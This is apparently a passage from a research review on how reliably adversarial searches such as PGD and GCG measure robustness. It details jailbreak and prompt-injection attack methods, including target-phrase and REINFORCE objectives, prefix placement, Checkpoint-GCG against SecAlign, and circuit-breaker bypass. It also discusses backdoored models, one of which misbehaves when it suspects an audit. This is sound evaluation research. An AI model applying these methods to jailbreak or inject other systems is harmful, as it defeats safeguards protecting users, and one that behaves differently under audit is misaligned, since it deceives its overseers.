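In recent tests, restarts and more computation changed PGD's results little. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports running PGD on 12 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. Restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven models where they were tried.

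They also found a less reassuring reason why extra steps often change nothing. Suppose the pixel from the earlier example is at its upper limit of 0.53, and the slope turns negative. The next step takes it to 0.51, where the slope is positive again, and the step after that returns it to 0.53. If every pixel repeats like this, the search is in a loop and will never find anything new. On eight of the twelve models, the search entered such a loop within 90 steps for at least half of the images on which it failed to fool the model. A tester who ran 1,000 steps instead of 100 would get the same result for most of those images, whether or not the model was robust on them.

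A smooth, level loss curve is similarly weak evidence of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD's progress on clothing-image classifiers adversarially trained at different strengths. The classifiers had similar average loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions, but their accuracy under attack differed substantially.

Removing the limit on how much an attack may change an image still exposes failed attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested attacks on classifiers for marks on paper ballots. When every pixel could take any value, a working attack would have reduced accuracy to zero, but a variant of PGD with momentum left one network at 16%. Plain PGD and Auto-PGD with the usual loss also failed the check, so the researchers began refining Auto-PGD. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 400 steps of PGD with a high limit against defenses that compress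 and reconstruct the image. All but one collapsed, and the paper attributes the survivor's apparent robustness to a masked gradient. Prompts have no comparable limit to remove, so checking a token attack requires some other problem with a known answer.

How closely PGD agrees with other attacks depends on the model. Doldo and colleagues compared plain PGD with the attack ensemble that RobustBench uses. The results were within 1 point of each other on four of five models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gap was within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. The ensemble includes versions of PGD, so close agreement partly reflects shared methods.

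Square Attack is a more independent comparison because it uses random search instead of gradients. It reduced the accuracy of the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57% with either loss. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only gradient attacks, but it does mean that gradient attacks alone can overstate a model's robustness.

Some researchers now make such comparisons a condition for publishing a robustness result. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum machine learning models, rules out any claim of robustness if PGD does worse than a gradient-free attack or a random change on a test example, or fails on one even with a very high limit. All 50 sets of results passed. Across the study, PGD produced the strongest attack 3,198 times and the gradient-free method did so twice.

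PGD is weakest as a reference attack when its settings are fixed. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each model, and its success on 49 models shows that fixed settings can work for a varied group of attacks. A single attack is less dependable. Auto-PGD was meant to improve on plain PGD, but Doldo and colleagues found a CIFAR-100 model on which Auto-PGD with the usual loss left 56.48% accuracy, while plain PGD left 45.02%.

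Even the choice of software affects an attack's results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, giving each the same maximum number of queries. It scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved on each image. Only a few did consistently well, different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and five contained programming errors. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that a model "survived PGD" unless it also gives the loss, the step size, the number of restarts and the code.

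The networks that Zhou and colleagues built could pass the first two checks, because extra restarts and steps would all miss the same planted images. Removing the limit wouldn't reveal these images either, since PGD could then succeed on others far from the original. Only an exact method is certain to find such failures, and exact methods work only on small networks. The largest that Tjeng and colleagues tested had about 107,000 units. For larger classifiers, people trust PGD because of how its results compare with exact answers on small networks and because it agrees with other attacks on large ones.

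## How token search works and where it stops short

GCG also uses gradients, but it lacks the track record that lets testers trust PGD on images. Researchers have repeatedly found lower losses and more jailbreaks than GCG did on the same models. GCG falls short partly because of its search method and partly because of the objective it optimizes.

### One step of GCG

The attacker first chooses a target phrase, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. GCG then tries to reduce the token-forcing loss. For a prompt x and a phrase made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₘ, this loss is

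L(x) = −ln p(t₁ | x) − ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − ln p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

To compute a gradient, GCG represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the chosen token's embedding. The multiplication also works when the entries are fractions, so the loss has a slope with respect to each entry. GCG uses a token's slope to estimate how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.

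A single gradient computation gives a slope for each of the roughly 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token suffix. Measuring their effects directly would take as many runs of the model. Zou and colleagues therefore combine the cheap estimates with a limited number of exact measurements:

1. Compute the slopes for every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative slopes.
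3. Draw B swaps at random from these lists, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model on each of the B new suffixes and calculate the actual loss.
5. Keep the new suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

If k is 256 and B is 512, the lists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests about a tenth of them. *Faster-GCG* (2024) contrasts this with the ideal step, which would make the best of all possible swaps.

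An attack can work with a poor gradient because it chooses between swaps by their measured loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a faster version of GCG that uses a predicted gradient and leaves the other steps unchanged.

Small differences in the search procedure can greatly affect how well it works. AutoPrompt, the older method, did far worse than GCG with the same number of candidates. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step and tests swaps only there.

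### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a token's embedding, but swapping the token is a large jump. Suppose the loss at distance z along the line from the current token's embedding to another token's embedding is 2 − z + z². The slope at z = 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts that the loss will fall from 2 to 0 at a token two units away, but it actually rises to 4.

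For a current token with embedding e and a replacement with embedding e′, the estimate is

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ ∇L · (e′ − e).

The product on the right depends on the jump's direction and length. If the gradient has length 1, a jump of length 2 that points almost straight downhill (cosine 0.9) has a predicted improvement of 1.8. A jump of length 10 that points mostly sideways (cosine 0.2) has a predicted improvement of 2.0. GCG ranks the sideways jump higher, although the estimate is least reliable for long jumps. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticizes GCG's ranking for this reason and gives more weight to direction.

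Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that if the slopes were accurate, GCG could make the top-ranked swap without testing a batch. They tried to improve the slopes by changing how GCG computes them. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each block adds the result of its calculation to a copy of its input. The gradient therefore has one part that passes through the calculation and another that passes along the copy. In most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, these two parts pointed in conflicting directions.

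Li and colleagues halved the part of GCG's gradient that passes through each layer's calculation. The share of 100 requests for which the model produced the exact target phrase rose from 54% to 72%, and a further refinement raised it to 87%. With both changes, the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 38% to 68%. The model was the same throughout, so many of GCG's failures came from its gradient and would have been poor evidence of robustness.

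In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well GCG's slopes predict real improvements. They wanted to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to some pattern in text. They took prompts from saved GCG runs on 50 features and tested new token swaps. Half of the swaps came from GCG's lists and half from the model's own predictions of likely tokens.

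Within GCG's lists, low-ranked tokens improved the prompt almost as often as high-ranked ones. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the slopes carried some information. But the model itself also suggested tokens that improved the prompt, and many of these ranked near the bottom of the whole vocabulary by slope. They were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which GCG would have left off its lists.

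A token search can even work without the gradient. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 token searches on four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It ran every search on 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each, under the same compute limit, and ranked the searches by the lowest loss they reached. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. RAL, a search that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

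The gradient still helped when the rest of the method was better. PAL came first, with an average rank of about 3, ahead of RAL, which is the same search without the gradient. PAL also did significantly better than GCG, though it differs only slightly in how it samples candidates. A tester who chose GCG because it is the standard method would have used a weaker search than necessary.

### Getting stuck

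Like GSAT, a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when the solution requires two changes at once. Take suffixes of two tokens, each of which can be a or b:

| Suffix | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A search that starts at aa and accepts only improvements stays there, because changing either token raises the loss to 3. It never tests bb, which has a loss of 0, unless it restarts from another suffix.

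The original GCG would escape aa because, in the pseudocode that Zou and colleagues published, the best suffix in each new batch replaces the current one even if its loss is higher. GCG therefore moves from aa to ab or ba, the only candidates. From either one, it can move to aa, with a loss of 2, or bb, with a loss of 0, so it moves to bb.

This rule helps only with shallow traps. Suppose a suffix has three tokens, each a or b, and the loss is 2 for aaa, 3 for any suffix with one b, 4 for any with two, and 0 for bbb. From aaa, GCG moves to a suffix with one b. The best swap from there leads back to aaa, so if every batch contains all possible swaps, GCG alternates between losses of 2 and 3 and never reaches bbb. Real batches contain only a small random sample of swaps, so the swap back to aaa may be missing, and the search then moves to another suffix instead.

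Published descriptions of GCG differ on this rule. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) says that each step starts from the suffix with the lowest loss so far, which would keep the search at aa. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG's loss can rise between steps, which matches the original pseudocode. Two reports of a failed GCG attack may therefore describe different searches.

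Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, made GCG less greedy by picking the next suffix at random from each batch of candidates. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between its loss and the lowest loss in the batch. A candidate whose loss is T above the lowest is therefore about 37% as likely to be picked as the best one. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate was 73.6%, compared with 68.7% for ordinary GCG, when measured by a simple check for refusal phrases. There was no clear difference under a stricter check by GPT-4o, and doubling the setting that controls T lowered the success rate under both checks.

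The same study shows how easily a failed search can be mistaken for robustness. GPT-4o judged that ordinary GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, probably because their more complex loss makes deep minima harder to find. But jailbreaks could be harder to find without being rarer. Each run also tested only about 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth as many as in the original GCG experiments.

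### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Some attacks avoid swaps by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens, a method called continuous relaxation. A position might be 60% one token and 40% another, with an embedding that is the weighted average of the two. The weights can change gradually, so the attacker can take small gradient steps, as in an attack on an image. At the end, the attack has to round each mixture to a real token.

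Rounding a mixture of tokens to a single token can undo the progress of a gradient search. Suppose that token a has embedding 0, token b has embedding 1, and the loss at a point z between them is 10(z − 0.4)². A mixture of 60% a and 40% b sits at 0.4 and has a loss of 0, so a search that finds it has solved the relaxed problem perfectly. But nobody can type a mixture, and this one rounds to a, which has a loss of 1.6. Token b would be worse, with a loss of 3.6.

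GBDA, one of the older attacks that GCG outperformed, represents each position by a set of probabilities over possible tokens and samples mixtures that each consist almost entirely of one token. Nothing in this procedure makes the probabilities themselves settle on a single token, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues explain in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024). PEZ, another older attack, rounds its embeddings to those of real tokens before computing each gradient but applies the resulting change to the unrounded embeddings.

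The 2024 paper adapts PGD to mixtures. After each gradient step, one projection makes the weights at every position nonnegative and makes them sum to 1. A second projection limits how evenly the weights may spread, using the quantity

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … ),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the weights. An even mixture of two tokens scores 0.5, a 90–10 mixture scores 0.18 and a single token scores 0. The attack then rounds each position to its heaviest token, measures the loss of the rounded prompt and remembers the best one so far. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later method that instead adds penalties to the loss to push mixtures toward single tokens.

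On Vicuna, PGD reached a success rate of 87% after 60 seconds of computing time per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. In one example, it narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. But Geisler and colleagues reported that PGD could go many steps without finding a better rounded prompt, and concluded that real prompts are much harder to find than mixtures of tokens.

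There is less reason to trust PGD on tokens than on images. In the group's 2025 experiments with the usual target phrase, GCG succeeded on 32% of requests to Llama 2 7B and PGD on only 17%. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 35% and PGD on 57%. The comparison isn't exact, since PGD could change 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had a suffix of 20. Still, a tester who used only one of the two attacks would have badly underestimated how vulnerable one of these models was.

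### How close the searches come to the lowest loss

The case for PGD on images rests partly on a study that restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were nearly equal. We looked for a similar study of GCG, with final losses from many seeds, and found none.

The closest evidence comes from Cardoso and colleagues, who ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones. Even runs from the same starting prompt ended at different activation levels, because GCG draws its candidates at random. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs was 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

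These runs used only 32 candidates per step, and a larger batch might have made the results more consistent. They also aimed to activate features rather than to jailbreak a model. But ordinary text had already supplied a strongly activating input for each feature, so when GCG ended far below that level, the search must have been the cause. Beam search, which builds a prompt one token at a time and keeps the best candidates, often succeeded on features where GCG failed, and vice versa.

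*Claudini* (2026) describes another test on a problem with a known solution. The attack had to find a 15-token prompt that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A low loss is possible because the prompt can ask the model to repeat the ten tokens. The researchers tried 25 existing attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 settings of each, and the lowest loss they reached was 1.41.

They then had AI agents write new search algorithms, with the same limit on computation per attack. The agents' best algorithm reached a loss about ten times lower, mostly by recombining and retuning parts of existing methods. The 25 older attacks had therefore all stopped well above the lowest achievable loss, even after extensive tuning. The new algorithms also did better in real attacks. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared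 with 82% of the time for the best tuned older method.

Varying the suffix length is a rougher check on the search, much like raising the limit on pixel changes in an image attack. A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to adjust, so the lowest achievable loss should not get much worse as length increases. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that random search results on Gemma-7B improved up to about 25 tokens and then got worse. With longer suffixes, the search was worse at finding a solution within its 1,000 steps.

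### The target phrase as a stand-in for harm

Even a search that always found the lowest loss could miss jailbreaks that don't begin with the target phrase. If the target were only "Sure", the search could also find a suffix that makes the model say it by telling it to forget the request and tell a harmless joke. Zou and colleagues made this harder by choosing a phrase that restates the request, but a model can still produce the whole phrase and then give a harmless answer.

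Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example of this. GCG found a suffix that gave the target phrase a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The attack had nearly succeeded by GCG's measure, but the model then continued harmlessly.

A low loss can also hide a refusal. Take a target phrase of ten tokens. Suppose that one suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.99. Its loss is

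−ln 0.05 − 9 × ln 0.99 ≈ 3.1.

A second suffix gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.7, for a loss of −10 × ln 0.7, or about 3.6. GCG ranks the first suffix higher because its loss is lower. But the first suffix gives the first token a probability of only 0.05, so a model that always picks the most likely token will not start with the target phrase and will probably refuse. Under the second suffix, the same model will produce the whole phrase.

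Liao and Sun found that some suffixes from GCG runs failed despite a low total loss because the loss on the first token was still high, while many suffixes with a higher total loss succeeded. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, therefore searched first for a suffix that produced only the first token, then used it as the starting point for a search targeting the full phrase. With the same total of 500 steps, the success rate on test requests to Llama-2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0%.

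GCG normally reports only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun instead tested every candidate that GCG generated during the search. On 30 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded for 6, while at least one candidate succeeded for 23, so selecting by loss missed working jailbreaks for 17 requests. The jailbroken requests had an average of more than 12,000 different successful suffixes each.

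If all 23 successes are real, selection by lowest loss had a detection power of at most 6/23, or 0.26, on these requests. Some may be false, because the automatic judges checked a vast number of candidates and a single mistake could make a failed request count as a success. But false positives alone are unlikely to explain thousands of successful suffixes per request, because each answer had to contain no refusal phrase and a separate model had to judge it harmful.

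Liao and Sun used the successful suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that writes new suffixes for any request. They tested it on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, including 56 for which every candidate from a GCG run had failed. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99 of the 100, so the model was vulnerable on at least 55 of those 56 requests despite GCG's failure.

The 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues replaces the target phrase altogether. Let R(y) be a judge's score for how harmful an answer y is, from 0 to 1. The attack tries to maximize

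Σ p(y | x) · R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. Any harmful answer now counts, whatever words it uses.

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the attack uses up to four at each step: an answer that begins with the target phrase, a randomly drawn answer, the model's most likely answer and, once the search has found one, the most likely harmful answer. Each answer's weight is its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of the four is harmful and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the harmful answer gets a weight of 1 and each harmless answer gets −1/3. The attack then changes the prompt to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely. This way of estimating a gradient from scored samples, called REINFORCE,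 comes from reinforcement learning.

The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests on which GCG succeeded with each objective. The last column gives the highest detection power the target phrase could have had, given that the number of vulnerable requests was at least the number REINFORCE broke.

| Model | Target phrase | REINFORCE | Highest possible power of target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
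| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% | 0.09 |

The circuit breaker defense trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. A tester who used the target phrase would have found this defense almost perfect. But when the researchers started from harmful answers they had already extracted from the undefended model, the attack success rate on those requests reached 50%.

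Some of this gain may come from the judge's errors, since the same judge guided the attack and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues published randomly chosen examples and saw no systematic problem, though the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, the objective mattered more than the gradient. Random swaps selected with the REINFORCE objective did much better than ordinary GCG, which uses gradients and the target phrase.

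Changing the phrase can help even without a judge. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard phrase with the response of a jailbroken copy of Gemma-3-12B, the model under attack. They tested each resulting suffix on 100 new requests, and the median success rate was more than 1.5 times as high as with the standard phrase. They concluded that the standard phrase is a bottleneck.

Search methods that reach a lower token-forcing loss usually find more jailbreaks. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked their 14 searches by jailbreak success instead of loss, the order barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90. But the loss of a single suffix is much weaker evidence about whether that suffix works, and a high final loss does not show that the model would refuse.

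### Beyond the suffix

GCG usually changes only the tokens after the request, although a user can also type text before it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested how much the position matters. They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests to each of five open models, once with the adversarial tokens at the end and once with them at the beginning. They also moved the finished tokens to the other position and counted an attack as successful if either position worked.

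| Model | Suffix, original position | Suffix, either position | Prefix, original position | Prefix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 97% | 83% | 99% |

Neither prefixes nor suffixes worked better on every model. On Qwen, a tester who searched only suffixes would have reported a 45% success rate, but at least 15 of the 55 requests where that search failed had a working prefix. On Mistral, a tester who searched only prefixes would have missed at least 23 jailbreaks.

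Position mattered even more when Eddoubi and colleagues tried tokens from one model on another. Suffixes that GCG had found on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position, and for 73% when the researchers also tried them at the beginning of the prompt. Part of this gain may come from the second attempt, since the study doesn't compare moving the suffix with trying a second suffix from a new run. The comparison between prefix search and suffix search doesn't have this problem, because each gets one attempt.

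*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) reports a similar effect on a model that generates text by gradually filling in a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. Prefixes succeeded substantially more often than suffixes. The loss also fluctuated during the attacks and poorly predicted which prompts worked.

The choice of starting point also restricts the search. Zou and colleagues started from a row of exclamation marks, while other attackers have started from suffixes that worked on earlier training checkpoints of the same model. When Ben-Tov and Sharif started from a human-written jailbreak, the median success rate on new requests more than doubled, though results varied much more between runs.

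The wording around the request can matter more than the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a long handwritten template in place of the usual request followed by a suffix. Every prompt they optimized with this template had a success rate above 60% on new requests, the best result of any change they tested. Most of that success came from the template rather than the optimized tokens. A search that only adds tokens to the plain request would have missed this template.

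## Successful prompts that searches missed

When testers know in advance that a successful input exists, they can directly measure how often an attack fails to find one. They can also discover misses later, when a stronger search succeeds where a weaker one failed. By either measure, token searches have missed a large share of the inputs that work, even on models trained to resist them.

### Testing an attack on a known answer

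Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on cases where they already know the right result. Zimmermann and colleagues built a test of this kind for attacks on image classifiers. The test problem has to resemble the defense closely, because an attack that works on an ordinary network may fail on a defended one. They therefore kept the defended network and replaced only its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label. For each image, the test has five steps:

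1. Make many altered versions of the image, some well inside the allowed region and some at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network, up to the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inner versions, and another label to the versions at the edge.
4. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

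The threat model allows every version of the image at the edge, and the new classifier labels each of them differently from the original, so an attack that finds no successful image has missed at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried about as many random images as the attack had used queries, to see how hard the test was. If random guessing succeeds, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

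Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses. For 11 of them, the attack used in the original evaluation failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The developers could have run the test before publishing and learned that their attacks were too weak, without anyone having to invent a better one.

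A failed test means that the defense's evaluation gives no reason to trust it, though the defense may still be strong. An attack can also pass the test and still be too weak, since the planted images may be easier to find than natural ones. Some defenses also use a detector that rejects suspicious images. The detector might reject almost nothing on the new problem, so an attack could pass while ignoring the detector. For these defenses, Zimmermann and colleagues added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects.

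### Brute force against guided search

Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to text in a 2023 study. They found a solution by brute force, instead of planting one, on GPT-2, a small early language model. In front of each of several pieces of Wikipedia text, they put every token sequence of a given length, or a random million if there were too many, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next.

Some text has almost the same continuation whatever comes before it. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the earlier text opens a square bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues used the rarest output they had seen as the target. The attack had to find any sequence that led to this output, and brute force had already found at least one.

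They built eight sets of such problems, in which the attack controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and tested two attacks on them, ARCA and GBDA. They also gave each attack more tokens than the known solution needed. The table shows the average share of problems solved and the factor by which a failed search would multiply the odds of robustness if the attack had the same power against a real model.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA solved | Factor | GBDA solved | Factor |
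|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as known solution | 11.1% | 1.12 | 3.1% | 1.03 |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 1.17 | 6.2% | 1.07 |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 1.35 | 8.8% | 1.10 |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 1.44 | 9.5% | 1.10 |

If the probability that a model is robust starts at 50%, a failed GBDA search would raise it to only 51%. If ARCA also failed, and the misses were independent, the probability would rise to 54%. A failed ARCA search alone, even with ten times the tokens, would raise it from 50% to only 59%.

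Random guessing could have found many of the targets, even though Carlini and colleagues set the problems so that only about one sequence in a million led to the target. At that rate, 118,000 random guesses would solve 11.1% of the problems, the same share that ARCA solved. A standard GCG run tests more than twice as many candidates.

One objection is that ARCA and GBDA are old attacks. Carlini and colleagues expected better ones, and conjectured that an improved text attack might make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. Within weeks of their June 2023 paper, a team that included two of the same researchers released GCG, which usually succeeded against Vicuna. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how powerful GCG is. But GCG's success showed that the earlier failures on Vicuna did not mean the model was robust.

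GPT-2 is also much smaller than a modern chatbot. Carlini and colleagues used it because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, and they argued that attacks which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on models that are harder to attack. Their other experiment supports this. When they tried to elicit toxic phrases with adversarial tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA without safety training and 8% on Vicuna.

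The 84% also shows how much an attack's power depends on its goal. On the same model, ARCA usually managed to elicit a toxic phrase but usually failed to elicit a rare token. This supports a more serious objection, that rare tokens are a poor stand-in for jailbreaks. The true power against jailbreaks could be higher than 11%, because many different answers count as a jailbreak and successful suffixes may be far more common than one in a million. It could also be lower, because developers train chatbots to avoid harmful answers, whereas nobody had trained GPT-2 to avoid the rare tokens.

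Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for. They propose the tests as a minimum standard, so an attack that fails them is unreliable, but one that passes must still be shown to work on real models.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can also test a search by training a backdoor into a model. A backdoor is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a password. The researchers know the trigger, so they can check whether the search finds it.

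The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave contestants open language models from the Pythia family and 100 texts that the models would produce when given hidden triggers. Contestants got the triggers for 20 of the texts as practice and had to find the remaining triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two scores. Recall measures how closely the proposed triggers match the planted ones, and the other measures how well the proposed triggers produce the target texts.

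*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall of the planted triggers was about 0.17, while random guesses scored 0.14 through accidental overlap. The contestants did much better at producing the target texts, because their searches missed the planted triggers but found other inputs that worked. For a jailbreak tester, any working input is a success, so the low recall doesn't mean that the searches had low detection power. Low recall matters more to a developer fixing the model, because blocking the inputs that the search found could leave the planted trigger working.

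*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches on models that answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password. GCG recovered a one-token password in 2.5% of cases. EPO, a variant of GCG that also favors natural-sounding text, recovered it in 5.1%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. A complete search for the one-token password only has to try each token in the vocabulary once.

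Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the search getting no signal until the whole password is present. If the model behaves the same with half the password as with none of it, getting half right does not lower the loss, so the search is no more likely to keep that half. Searches for natural jailbreaks probably get more signal, since a suffix that nearly works often makes compliance somewhat more likely. The test is also strict because it counts only the password itself as a success. Some other prompts that the searches found also made the models answer wrongly, though less consistently than the password did.

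Graham and colleagues tested EPO on another of their models, which gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO found no suitable prompts when it optimized for wrong answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize the trigger from the model's internal activity, and had EPO optimize the classifier's signal instead. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown weakness doesn't have.

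Searches for triggers can also do much better than these results suggest. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a method that runs each model under 510 different settings and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Khilar's own method compares a model's weights with those of ordinary versions, without searching inputs, and picks out the token to which training has made the model unusually sensitive. On two small models, its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew the method could train a backdoor to evade it, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor either.

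### Starting from an easier model

Nobody plants jailbreaks in commercial models, and brute force is too slow to find them, so the evidence on defended models comes from stronger searches. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to follow the user's request and ignore instructions hidden in other material. In most tests, a hidden instruction told the model to print "Hacked", and GCG added a 20-token suffix to that instruction. An attack succeeded if the answer began with that word, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful.

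Training changes a model's weights gradually, and developers can save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Yang and colleagues used these as stepping stones:

1. Run GCG on the undefended model until it finds a suffix that works.
2. Use that suffix as the starting point for GCG on the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat until the search reaches the finished, defended model.

Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one usually needs only small changes to work on the next. The method, Checkpoint-GCG, runs GCG unchanged but from a better starting point. The table shows success rates on 50 prompts for each model and defense. In the "matched steps" column, standard GCG ran on the finished model for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total on the same prompt.

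| Defense and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, matched steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, standard GCG succeeded on 3 of the 50 prompts, but at least 44 had a working suffix. Its detection power on these prompts was at most 3/44, or 0.07, and the extra steps raised that limit only to 0.14. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide but still far apart, at 2% to 16% for standard GCG and 76% to 94% for Checkpoint-GCG.

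Nearly half of the new search's successful attacks on this model took fewer than 1,000 steps across all checkpoints combined, while standard GCG often ran for thousands of steps on a prompt and failed.

Checkpoint-GCG succeeded more often when it used more checkpoints. On 20 prompts, its success rate was 20% with 5 checkpoints, 45% with 12, 90% with 29 and 100% with 64. One would expect this if the method works by keeping each new problem close to one it has already solved.

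Other starting points helped much less. GCG's success rate stayed at 6% when it started from random tokens or from the word "Hacked" repeated. Starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt raised the rate to 16%. Yang and colleagues also tried three published improvements to GCG, with the matched number of steps, and these reached 2%, 10% and 16%. A tester who tried only these variations would have seen each one mostly fail, and could have concluded that SecAlign was close to robust.

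The result also held for other injected instructions and another search method. On 20 prompts that each had a different injected instruction, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 15% for standard GCG with the same number of steps. BEAST, a gradient-free search, went from 0% to 80% success on 20 prompts when it started from the checkpoints. Yang and colleagues also looked for a single suffix that would work on many prompts. The suffix Checkpoint-GCG found using ten prompts worked on 75% of 198 others, while the standard search found none that worked on any of them.

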